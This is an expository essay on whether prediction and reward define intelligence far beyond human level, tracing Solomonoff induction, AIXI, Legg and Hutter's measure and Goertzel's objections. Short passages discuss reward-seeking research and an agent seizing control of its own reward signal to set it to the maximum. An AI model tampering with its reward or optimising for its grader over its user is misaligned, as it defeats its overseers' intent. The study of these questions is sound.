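# Whether prediction and reward are foundational to general intelligence far beyond human level

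## Ben Goertzel's question and the terms it needs

Several mathematical theories of artificial intelligence (AI) define intelligence as the ability to predict what will happen and to collect reward. On one reading of these theories, a perfect predictor and reward-maximiser is the upper limit of superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to that reading in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (11 March 2012). He accepted that prediction and reward matter a great deal to human and animal intelligence, but called it "rather presumptuous" to assume the same of minds vastly more intelligent than ours.

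Some researchers still make the claim he disputed. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), describes AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent of this kind, as "the theoretical limit of superintelligence". Its co-authors include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who built much of the theory Goertzel was answering.

### Agents, environments and reward

The vocabulary of the dispute comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical feedback. An agent is the thing that acts, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number indicating how well it is doing, and then takes an action. All the observations, rewards and actions so far make up the history, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on that history. Formally,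 a policy assigns a probability to each possible action given the history, and an environment assigns a probability to each possible observation-reward pair.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines an agent's goal through a numerical reward because the alternatives are too restrictive. An agent with a built-in goal can only ever have that one, and an agent that takes its goal in words must already understand language, which is too much to require even of a dog or a cat. A reward signal avoids both problems, since whoever designs the environment can attach the reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else.

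Their worked example is the Two Coins Game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins (a dollar) if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise, and the game repeats. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation and the payout is the reward.

Expected reward is the average of the possible rewards, each weighted by its probability. Two fair coins show one head half the time, no heads a quarter of the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so guessing one earns $0.50 a round on average, and either other guess earns $0.25. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads has probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, one head 0.32 and no heads 0.04. The best guess is then two, which earns $0.64 a round on average, while a player who keeps guessing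 one earns $0.32. Two becomes the best guess once each coin's chance of heads exceeds two thirds.

The player doesn't know about the bias and has to infer it from past tosses. Sixteen heads in the first twenty tosses would be a strong hint, because a fair coin gives sixteen or more only about six times in a thousand. In this game, the player uses prediction to choose the best action, and the reward measures how good that action was.

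The game is unusually simple in that a guess has no effect on the next toss. In chess, or in running a business, actions change what comes later, and an agent may do well to give up reward now for more later. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36. The second catches up around round 640 and leads from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get. Discounting, a common way to set that weight, multiplies each reward by a fixed factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead counts as 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead counts for almost nothing.

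Reward is different from a utility function, though the two are easy to confuse. Reward is a signal that the agent receives from outside while the game is running. A utility function describes the agent's preferences by giving higher numbers to the outcomes it prefers, whether or not any signal arrives. For example, a player who secretly wanted the house to win would give higher utility to the rounds in which he won nothing, but the game would still pay him by the same rule as everyone else.

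### How to grade a forecast

In this literature, prediction means using what has been observed to assign probabilities to what has not yet been observed. A probability is harder to grade than a guess about coins, because someone who gives rain an 80% chance is not simply wrong if the day stays dry.

An obvious rule is to pay forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to what actually happened. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, show how this goes wrong. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has an 80% chance. If she says so, she earns 0.8 on eight days out of ten and 0.2 on the other two, which averages 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If she claims to be certain, she earns 1 on eight days and nothing on two, which averages 0.80. The rule pays her to exaggerate. (Yudkowsky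 and Soares give 0.64 for the honest report, leaving out the 0.04. The conclusion is the same.)

The log score removes the incentive. A forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The best possible score is zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The older Brier score also removes the incentive. Its penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The table gives the average result under each rule for the forecaster who believes 80%.

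| Probability she claims | Linear score (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.526 | 0.170 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.500 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.545 | 0.170 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.929 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity | 0.200 |

Under the linear rule, every step towards certainty improves her expected score. Under the other two, reporting her true belief gives a better expected score than any other report, whatever that belief is. Statisticians call such rules strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Brier's work of 1950 and credit McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition, in 1956.

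The log score is the only differentiable proper rule that depends solely on the probability given to what happened, ignoring how the forecaster spread the rest. It also adds up across questions. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 0.9 to dry ground has given 0.72 to "blue and dry". The logarithm of 0.72 is the sum of the other two logarithms, so the total score is the same whether the grader asks one question or two. With squared errors, the penalties for the two parts add up to 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, while the penalty for the combined forecast, graded as a single yes-or-no question, is 0.078. Developers train today's language models on the log score, rewarding them for the probability they gave to the next piece of text.

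Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from results like these that there is, roughly speaking, only one good way to score prediction, and that minds with the same information converge on the same forecasts as they improve. The second point is safer than the first. The true probabilities score best under every strictly proper rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that these rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 90% beats one of 69% on the Brier score but loses to it on the log score. Any real mind is an imperfect forecaster, so its rank can depend on the choice of rule.

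Aims do not converge in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Alice, who likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob, who has the opposite tastes. If a pineapple pizza arrives, Alice has failed and Bob has succeeded, but nobody can judge that without knowing what each of them wanted. In the reward framework, the environment's designer sets the standard for success by deciding what earns reward.

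Skill at prediction and success at collecting reward also don't always go together. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that is too complex for the agent to predict but always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, including one that does nothing. A reader commenting under Goertzel's post made a sharper distinction, saying that prediction is a standard for intelligence itself, while reward is a standard for the creature that uses it.

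### Three senses of "foundational"

Someone who calls prediction and reward foundational to intelligence may be talking about a measure (a way of scoring intelligence from outside), a mechanism (how a mind works inside) or an aim (what the mind cares about). In much of the argument since 2012, people have defended the claim in one of these senses against critics who had another in mind.

In the coin game with fair coins, a device that always outputs "one" earns the highest expected reward available, although no part of it predicts anything. An agent's reward therefore doesn't show whether it works by prediction. Legg and Hutter say explicitly that their framework describes the roles of agent and environment but not how either works. The device fails once the coins may be biased. Earning high reward without prediction may be much harder across a wide range of environments, and it would take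 a proof to establish whether it is impossible.

Yudkowsky and Soares also define intelligence by the work it does. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles all turn other kinds of energy into motion, but have almost nothing else in common. Similarly, the stock market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, but they share hardly any internal structure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore use "prediction" to name a kind of work, not a component that an engineer could find by opening up the machine.

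Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training a system with reward does not generally make reward its aim. He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, which were mostly about rubbish, so the robot may not want to press the button even if it later learns how it works. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes and produced humans who care about friends, food and dogs. Turner later limited the argument to one family of training methods, in which reward adjusts the policy directly, and he allows that reward can become an aim. His essay shows that we need further evidence to conclude that a system selected for high reward wants reward, but it does not settle what any particular system wants.

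That question can be tested experimentally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines a reward-seeker as a model that optimises for what it believes its grader rewards, so changing those beliefs should change its behaviour. But a change in behaviour does not by itself show that the model is seeking reward. If researchers convince a model that its grader prefers a certain style of code and the model adopts that style, it may be after the reward, or it may have inferred that the user would like the style too. The test therefore has to make the grader's preferences conflict with the user's and check which the model follows.

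A single player can also fit some of the three senses and not others. A gambler who cares only about the dollars but plays badly has reward as an aim and scores poorly on the measure. A statistician who tracks the bias perfectly but plays only to pass an afternoon has prediction as a mechanism and a high score, with no interest in the money.

Goertzel shifts between these senses in his post. His own earlier definition of intelligence measures the degree to which a system "can be modeled as" pursuing rewards efficiently, and leaves open how the system works inside. The view he rejects, that vastly superhuman intelligence "is well characterized" by prediction and reward, is also most naturally read as a claim about measurement. But when he wonders whether a "fixation on maximizing reward" belongs to an early stage of mind, he is talking about aims. A reply that answers one of these doubts may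 not answer the other.

### What "far beyond human level" adds

Nobody can yet test claims about minds far above ours on actual examples, as people can with claims about human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold for superintelligence at a system that, in virtually every field, can reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AI systems in 2026 already exceed people at many tasks, and Genewein and colleagues cite new mathematical proofs and the discovery of nearly a thousand Linux kernel vulnerabilities. But none of these systems has the general superintelligence that the dispute is about.

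No intelligence far beyond human level is available to inspect, so arguments about it have to rest on theorems, extrapolation or analogy. Theorems cover every agent that meets their conditions, whatever it is made of, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions. A theorem about agents that receive a reward signal cannot show that reward is the right thing to study. Some results are also true but of little practical use. For example, no computer will play provably perfect chess by searching the whole game tree, yet very strong chess takes only a small fraction of that computation. Extrapolation extends trends in existing systems, but Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence may be very different from anything on the trend line. They doubt that people would even recognise a superintelligence if given one, since no existing benchmark measures general ability above the human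 range and ordinary tasks would not reveal it.

The ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, an apparently intelligent being that scientists study for generations without understanding, is a recurring analogy in this debate. Goertzel used it in 2012. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) opens with the same ocean, then distinguishes several ways in which a mind might be alien. It might have greater abilities of a recognisable kind, goals that people don't share but can describe, or ideas that people would not have found but can follow once they see them. It might also use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. As Pierucci and colleagues say, whether trained models contain any such distinctions is an empirical question.

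Even the last possibility would not by itself make a mind impossible to measure. The log score needs only a probability and an outcome, so people could still score a forecaster whose concepts nobody could translate, provided they could tell which outcome had occurred.

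## 1964 to 2010: how prediction and reward became a definition of intelligence

Ray Solomonoff published a general theory of prediction in 1964. In 2000 Marcus Hutter combined it with a theory of choosing actions for reward, and in 2007 he and Shane Legg used the combination to define intelligence. Goertzel published his own version of the definition in 2010, two years before he questioned the approach.

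### Solomonoff induction

Intelligence tests often contain number series such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected next number is 10, since the kth number so far has been 2k. But as Legg and Hutter point out, the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and it gives 58 next. This polynomial equals 2k + 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), and the second term is zero at the first four places and 48 at the fifth. Changing the multiplier in front of the brackets can make the fifth number anything, so the first four numbers don't determine it. People answer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

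Solomonoff made the preference exact by treating hypotheses as computer programs. Each program outputs a possible sequence of observations, or probabilities for the next one. Programs are strings of bits, so a shorter program can count as a simpler hypothesis. Before any data arrive, a program of n bits gets a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. These starting weights are called the universal prior, and the universal computer that runs the programs is called the reference machine. If the doubling rule takes 20 bits and the polynomial takes 40, the doubling rule starts with 2^20, or about a million, times as much weight.

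The predictor learns by Bayes' rule. After each observation, it multiplies every program's weight by the probability that program gave to the observation, then rescales the weights. A program that outputs one definite sequence gives everything else a probability of zero, so a single error removes it. A program that outputs probabilities gains or loses weight gradually. The predictor's forecast is the weighted average of the remaining programs' forecasts. After 2, 4, 6, 8, the weights of the two rules are still in a ratio of a million to one, so 58 keeps a small probability. If 58 comes up, the doubling rule is removed and the polynomial remains. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the method to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

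This predictor's total error stays below a fixed limit, however long the sequence runs. If a program of L bits generates the data, that program starts with weight 2^(−L) and never makes an error, so the predictor as a whole gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−L). Its total log loss, in base 2, is therefore at most L bits. Suppose the data are zeros and ones, and the predictor always guesses the likelier one. Each time it guesses wrongly, it has given the true bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit of loss, so it can make at most L wrong guesses. If the rule takes 100 bits to write down, the predictor makes at most 100 errors over an endless sequence, even though it starts with no information about the rule.

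Nobody can predict every coin toss, so for random sources the limit applies to the loss beyond that of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from the start. This extra loss is at most the length in bits of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. Genewein and colleagues describe the result as a claim about data efficiency, meaning that no predictor has a lower total error on average over all computable environments.

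No computer can add up the weights exactly, because some programs run forever without producing their next output and no general method can identify them all in advance. For the same reason, no computer can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but most strings can't be compressed much. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Switching to another reference machine changes an object's complexity by at most the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other, though researchers later disagreed about how much this difference matters.

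### Prediction as compression

Predicting well and compressing well are the same task. If a forecaster gives a text probability p, a standard technique called arithmetic coding can compress the text to a file of about −log₂ p bits, and anyone with a copy of the forecaster can recover the text from the file. For example, a text with a probability of 1/8 needs about 3 bits. A program that compresses a text to n bits has also, in effect, given it a probability of 2^(−n). The size of the compressed file is the forecaster's log score with the sign reversed.

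Matt Mahoney proposed in 1999 that text compression should replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Compressed file size gives a graded result, whereas the Turing test gives only a pass or a fail. According to Legg and Hutter, the best compressors in 2007 needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English. People, who can also use general knowledge and the logic of an argument, needed about 1 bit. In terms of prediction, the compressors typically gave the character that came next a probability of about 35%, and people gave it 50%. The two tests are connected because a machine fails the Turing test by producing sentences that a person would be unlikely to produce, and a program that compresses dialogue extremely well can accurately estimate how unlikely those sentences are.

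The Hutter Prize, which began in 2006, applies the idea to 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. The extract would shrink to about 19 megabytes at 1.5 bits per character, or 12.5 megabytes at 1 bit. Hutter picked Wikipedia as a snapshot of human knowledge and saw the contest as a way to reduce "the slippery concept of intelligence to hard file size numbers". Genewein and colleagues now describe training large language models as a resource-limited approximation to the same kind of compression.

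Legg and Hutter doubted that compression was a complete test of intelligence. They were not sure that a powerful compressor would easily become a general AI. They also noted that a young child knows a great deal about how to get by in the world, but almost none of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

Legg and Hutter made a related objection to the C-Test, which José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had developed in the late 1990s. The person taking it only watches, and they argued that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". The questions look like those in an IQ test, but the test sets their difficulty using a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has complexity 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has complexity 12, because it interleaves two simpler series. Legg and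 Hutter found the results of people who took the test intuitively reasonable.

### AIXI

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's predictor to decide what to do. Hutter writes its rule for choosing the action at step k in one line. In the version below, braces show what each operation ranges over.

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards.

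| Part of the formula | What it does |
|---|---|
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | Keeps only those programs that, when the reference machine U runs them on the agent's actions, output exactly these observations and rewards |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | Gives program q its weight, which halves with each bit of its length ℓ(q) |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | Adds up the reward from the current step k to the last step of the agent's life, m |
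| Σ{oₖrₖ} … Σ{oₘrₘ} | Averages over everything the environment might send back |
| max{aₘ} and the earlier maxima | Assumes that the agent will take the best available action at each later step |
| argmax{aₖ} | Returns the action that has the highest resulting value now |

Each program q is a candidate environment. AIXI learns by excluding programs that fail to reproduce the observations and rewards it has already received, up to step k − 1. The averages and maxima alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before choosing the next. A chess program searches in a similar way, alternating its own best move with its opponent's best reply, but AIXI uses a weighted average of possible events in place of the opponent's reply.

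In an invented example of the formula, AIXI can pull a left lever or a right one, and only two programs are candidates for its environment. In both programs, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. The right lever gives nothing in the shorter program and 1 in the other, which is two bits longer. The two extra bits cut the longer program's weight to a quarter of the shorter one's, so the shorter program has a probability of 80% and the longer one 20%. With one pull remaining, the expected reward is 0.5 for the left lever and 0.2 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one.

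With ten pulls remaining, always pulling the left lever earns 5. If the agent tries the right lever first, there is a 20% chance that it gives a reward, and the agent then collects 10 in total. Otherwise the agent goes back to the left lever and collects 4.5 from the other nine pulls. Trying the right lever first therefore earns 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 on average, so AIXI tries it. This is the better choice whenever more than four pulls remain. Many learning systems need an explicit bonus to make them explore, but Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores without one, and only when the information should increase its total reward.

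AIXI is optimal in the sense that it earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents can beat it in individual environments. Hutter adds that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one, and that a variant of AIXI eventually does as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. One would expect AIXI to be an optimal forecaster if it were rewarded for correct forecasts, but by 2012 Hutter could prove "only weak and limited" results of that kind.

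No computer can run AIXI because it contains Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter calls it a theory or definition more than an algorithm. The strongest approximation researchers had built by 2012, MC-AIXI-CTW, combined a data-compression method with a search that samples possible futures. The same program learned noughts and crosses, a small form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules or any other knowledge specific to each game, though all three are small environments.

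### A score for every agent

To turn this theory into a definition of intelligence, Legg and Hutter took ten of psychologists' definitions of human intelligence that seemed to them to share a perspective, and looked for common features. In all of them, an individual interacts with an environment, succeeds or fails at some goal, and has to cope with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and wrote the idea as a formula.

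Υ(π) = Σ{μ in E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and E contains every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is thus its expected reward across all these environments, with simpler ones weighted more. An environment of complexity 10 counts 1,024 times as much as one of complexity 20.

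Legg and Hutter excluded environments that are not computable because some have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them, and most would contain little structure for an agent to learn. They limited total reward instead of discounting future rewards because a discount factor sets how far ahead an agent effectively looks, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. A factor of 0.95, for example, gives a horizon of about 20 steps. Discounting would also have produced a different definition of intelligence for each value of the factor, and they wanted only one.

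The environments have unequal weights because nobody can give infinitely many environments equal weight, and because Legg and Hutter wanted agents that apply Occam's razor to do better on average. They stress "on average" with an example in which a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" wins the note and every "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player says yes without hesitation, and the man shoots him. A player who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. The first player still made the more intelligent choice, given what he knew, so a measure of intelligence should use expected success over many environments, not the outcome in one.

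By construction, AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter also compare a series of simple agents lower on the scale. An agent that acts at random does badly, except where any action earns reward. A better agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This agent fails in an environment that rewards only switching between "up" and "down", because it doesn't consider its previous action. A table that covers the last two steps solves the problem.

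Neither agent looks ahead, and the paper's slide environment shows how this reduces their reward. At the bottom of a playground slide, an agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. At the top, it slides down whatever action it takes, and earns sixteen times what it would have earned by resting at that step. All rewards halve with each step, which keeps the total bounded. An agent that always rests earns 1/16 over its life, while one that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/3. The table-keeping agents compare only the next reward, so they stay at the bottom unless a random action sends them up. An agent that adds up its estimates for the next two rewards climbs.

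Legg and Hutter also rank the first table-keeping agent above Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess is a single environment with a fairly long description, so it adds very little to the sum. Deep Blue is useless in every other environment, including very simple ones where a table of past rewards would help. The argument is informal, since nobody can calculate either score exactly. It also depends on the reference machine, because a machine with chess built in would need few bits to specify the game. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, argued that the measure is biased unless something constrains the choice of reference machine.

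Legg and Hutter do not assume people would score well. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they think some learning algorithms might score about as well as people. If so, a machine could score far above people on this scale without being much better at anything people do.

### How Legg and Hutter defended the definition

A definition built on reward leaves out any mind that has no goal. Legg and Hutter accept that such a mind might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequence. That is a good reason to give an agent a goal when testing it, but it does not show that every intelligent mind has one.

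Reward can give an agent a goal without building it in or explaining it in words, as animal trainers do with food. The drawback, which animal researchers know well, is that a subject may do badly either because it can't solve the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

The definition also ignores how much computation an agent uses. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Pei Wang had both included limited resources in their definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter considered this either unnecessary or wrong. They argued that if every possible machine has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used so much of it. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more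 intelligent for having a smaller brain. Legg and Hutter still considered efficiency a central aim of AI research, and their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from little data.

At conferences, some people told Legg and Hutter that the definition was obviously wrong, while others said it was obviously right and that everybody already knew it. One of the two researchers followed a critic who had called it wrong out of the conference centre and down the street, begging for an explanation, but did not get one. Other objections were more specific.

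The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Such a machine could in principle also score highly on the universal measure. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they "simply do not care". A machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the ability they want to measure, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They respond in the same way to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following rules. Searle takes it to show that a system can behave intelligently without understanding anything. For Legg and Hutter, understanding matters only if it affects performance, in which case the measure already accounts for it. They say the same of consciousness, emotion and creativity, and expect that creativity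 does affect performance. These replies fit their stated aim of building powerful and flexible machines.

A different objection is that the real universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics, including the laws of quantum theory, rules out simulation by a computer. Even if physicists found such a law, computable models would remain extremely accurate in a huge range of situations, and an agent that could handle those models would probably still do well.

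Legg and Hutter concede more on the source of reward. The universe does not assign reward to particular agents. In people, something inside the body interprets events as good or bad, as when a hot stove causes pain. But an agent with full control of its own reward could set it permanently to the maximum, and the framework would become meaningless. They compare this to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have three parts: the agent, the environment, and a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. They included the goal system in the environment for convenience. Hutter later considered what AIXI might do if it had access to its reward mechanism. He guessed that it would probably leave the mechanism alone, because tampering could lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run, but he regarded the question as largely unexplored.

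Some critics cited David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats any other on average over all possible problems. The theorem gives every problem equal weight, which Legg and Hutter do not do. They allow that some other theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though they knew of none. They add that if people scored above such a limit, it would prove that human minds contain something no computer can reproduce.

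The replies meet most of these objections, but they don't show that the definition holds for minds far above ours. Legg and Hutter support it mainly by deriving it from expert definitions of human intelligence, showing that it ranks some very simple agents sensibly, and connecting it to the theory of optimal learning agents, AIXI in particular. The connection to AIXI concerns the top of the scale, where it shows that an agent with a very high score would be extremely good at earning reward in a wide range of environments. But it is still an assumption that intelligence far above ours consists in that ability. AIXI's place at the top follows from the definition, so it can't support this assumption.

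### Goertzel's versions

Goertzel had reached a similar view before he knew of Hutter's work. In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* he says that his first book, *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993), proposed something like Hutter's approach, with much less mathematical rigour. By 2006 he defined intelligence as achieving "complex goals in complex environments". Legg and Hutter include this definition in their survey as related to their own. They mention that he expected the AI system he was then building to do arbitrarily well, given enough resources, on the ranking of agents from which they derived their measure.

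Goertzel uses "complex" to mean rich in patterns. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which collects his definitions, gives the original formal idea, that a pattern in something is a way of producing it from parts that together are simpler than the thing itself. For example, "print zero a trillion times" is a pattern in a string of a trillion zeros. His notion of complexity is therefore close to the theory of compression that Solomonoff and Hutter used.

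He differed from them over which goals and environments should count. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, wanted a definition that was neither too abstract nor too closely modelled on people, and made it relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. The formal version followed a year later. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, argued that people and practical AI systems combine some universality with some specialisation for particular goals and environments. His first measure, pragmatic general intelligence, has this form:

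Π(π) = Σ{μ, g, T} ν(μ) γ(g, μ) τ(g, μ, T) V(π, μ, g, T)

As before, π is the agent and μ is an environment. The agent now receives a goal g as a separate input, which is a function that turns the history so far into rewards. ν(μ) is the weight given to each environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight given to each goal in that environment. T is a stretch of time, and τ is 1 if T is a sensible period over which to judge the goal and 0 if not. V is the reward the agent can expect from pursuing the goal for that long.

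Whoever uses the formula chooses the weights. Someone comparing household robots could give most of the weight to kitchens and cleaning, and almost none to the abstract environments that dominate Legg and Hutter's sum. Goertzel and Monroe's *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* gives a reason to think such differences matter. It argues that any intelligence with limited resources will combine general principles, such as Solomonoff induction, with structures that reflect its own tasks and surroundings. But when users choose the weights, an agent no longer has a single score. Two people who choose different weights may rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and it is hard to say which weights would be realistic for a mind far above ours.

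The second measure, efficient pragmatic general intelligence, divides the expected reward by Q, the amount of computation the agent used. If one agent gets 0.8 with 100 units of computation and another gets 0.6 with 10, the first has the higher pragmatic score but the second is 7.5 times as efficient. Legg and Hutter had rejected this step with their example of the rat. The efficiency score falls towards zero as computation grows without limit, so an agent like AIXI, which no finite amount of computation can run, is no longer the ideal.

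Dividing by Q can also overrate agents that use very little computation. In the Two Coins Game, with coins that land heads 80% of the time, a player who has learned the bias earns $0.64 a round and a device that always guesses "one" earns $0.32. If learning takes 100 units of computation and the device uses 1, the device scores fifty times as high. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* mentions the alternative of treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives and balancing them against success at the agent's goals. This would avoid the problem but may not produce a single number.

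Goertzel also separated how well an agent does from how widely it does well. He measured breadth as the entropy of the agent's success across contexts, which grows as the success spreads out. An agent that succeeds in only one context has a breadth of 0 bits, and one that succeeds equally in eight equally weighted contexts has a breadth of 3 bits. This measure let him distinguish general AI from narrow AI without assuming, as the comparison with Deep Blue does, that a broad but weak agent is more intelligent than a brilliant specialist.

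All of these measures still define intelligence as success at earning reward, and Goertzel included his own work when he questioned the approach in 2012. He still thought it useful "to an extent", but was reluctant to accept it as "a general foundational understanding of intelligence", as he put it in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*

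## 2012: Goertzel's reasons for doubt and the replies to each

Goertzel wrote *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* after a conversation on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence. More and more people in that field, he thought, were reading Hutter's mathematics as a description of minds far above ours. His reasons for doubt take up only a few sentences each, and he called them speculative. They concern the experience of time, the end of scarcity, the ocean in *Solaris*, and some large systems that already exist. (He also complained that the mathematics had so far worked only on toy problems, which is an objection about engineering in 2012.)

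The post was part of a wider disagreement. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel debated related questions by letter with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of advanced AI. They wrote to each other from January until 11 March, the day of the post. Goertzel said that he used a goal-based view of intelligence to guide his own engineering, but believed that it missed something.

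### A mind without a flow of time

If superintelligent minds do not experience time as a linear flow, Goertzel suggests, prediction may be only "semi-relevant" to them.

Solomonoff's theory requires only an order in which the data arrive, regardless of how a mind experiences time. Legg and Hutter number an agent's observations in that order. The unobserved data can even lie in the past, as when a geologist predicts what a drill will bring up from rock that formed a hundred million years ago.

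Changing the order of prediction has a limited effect. In the earlier weather example, the forecaster began with the sky and gave 0.72 to "blue and dry". If she instead starts with the ground, giving 0.75 to dry ground and 0.96 to a blue sky when the ground is dry, the product is again 0.72, so her total log score is the same. Solomonoff's limit on errors can change when the data are reordered, but if a program can restore the original order, the limit rises by at most roughly the length of that program.

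Prediction would lose its use only for a mind with nothing left to observe. Two centuries ago, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined something close to this, an intellect that knew every force and the position of every particle, and for which "nothing would be uncertain". Even that intellect still predicts, because it calculates the future from the present. It assigns probability 1 to whatever happens, so it gets a perfect log score. No physical mind could know this much, because information travels no faster than light, and there are always events whose light has not yet arrived.

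A mind that acts on the world needs more than an ordering of data. It needs the structure in Legg and Hutter's framework, where the agent and the environment take turns and an action can affect only what comes later. A mind that only contemplated could perhaps do without this structure.

Physics gives some support to Goertzel's premise. In *The Physics of 'Now'*, Hartle (2008) argues that past, present and future describe how certain systems, including people, process information, and are not features of spacetime. His model robot photographs its surroundings at regular intervals, keeps the last few pictures in a row of registers and deletes the oldest each time. An "unconscious" process uses all the pictures to update a simplified model of the world, and a "conscious" process uses that model and the newest picture to make predictions and decisions. The robot's present is the newest picture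 and its flow of time is the movement of pictures along the row, so different wiring would give it a different experience of time.

| Robot | Pictures that its conscious process uses | How it would experience time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The newest | One present and a remembered past |
| Split screen | The newest and one older picture | Two presents, equally vivid |
| Always behind | One older picture | A delayed present, with memories of what came after it |
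| No schema | All of them equally, without a model | No division between past and present |

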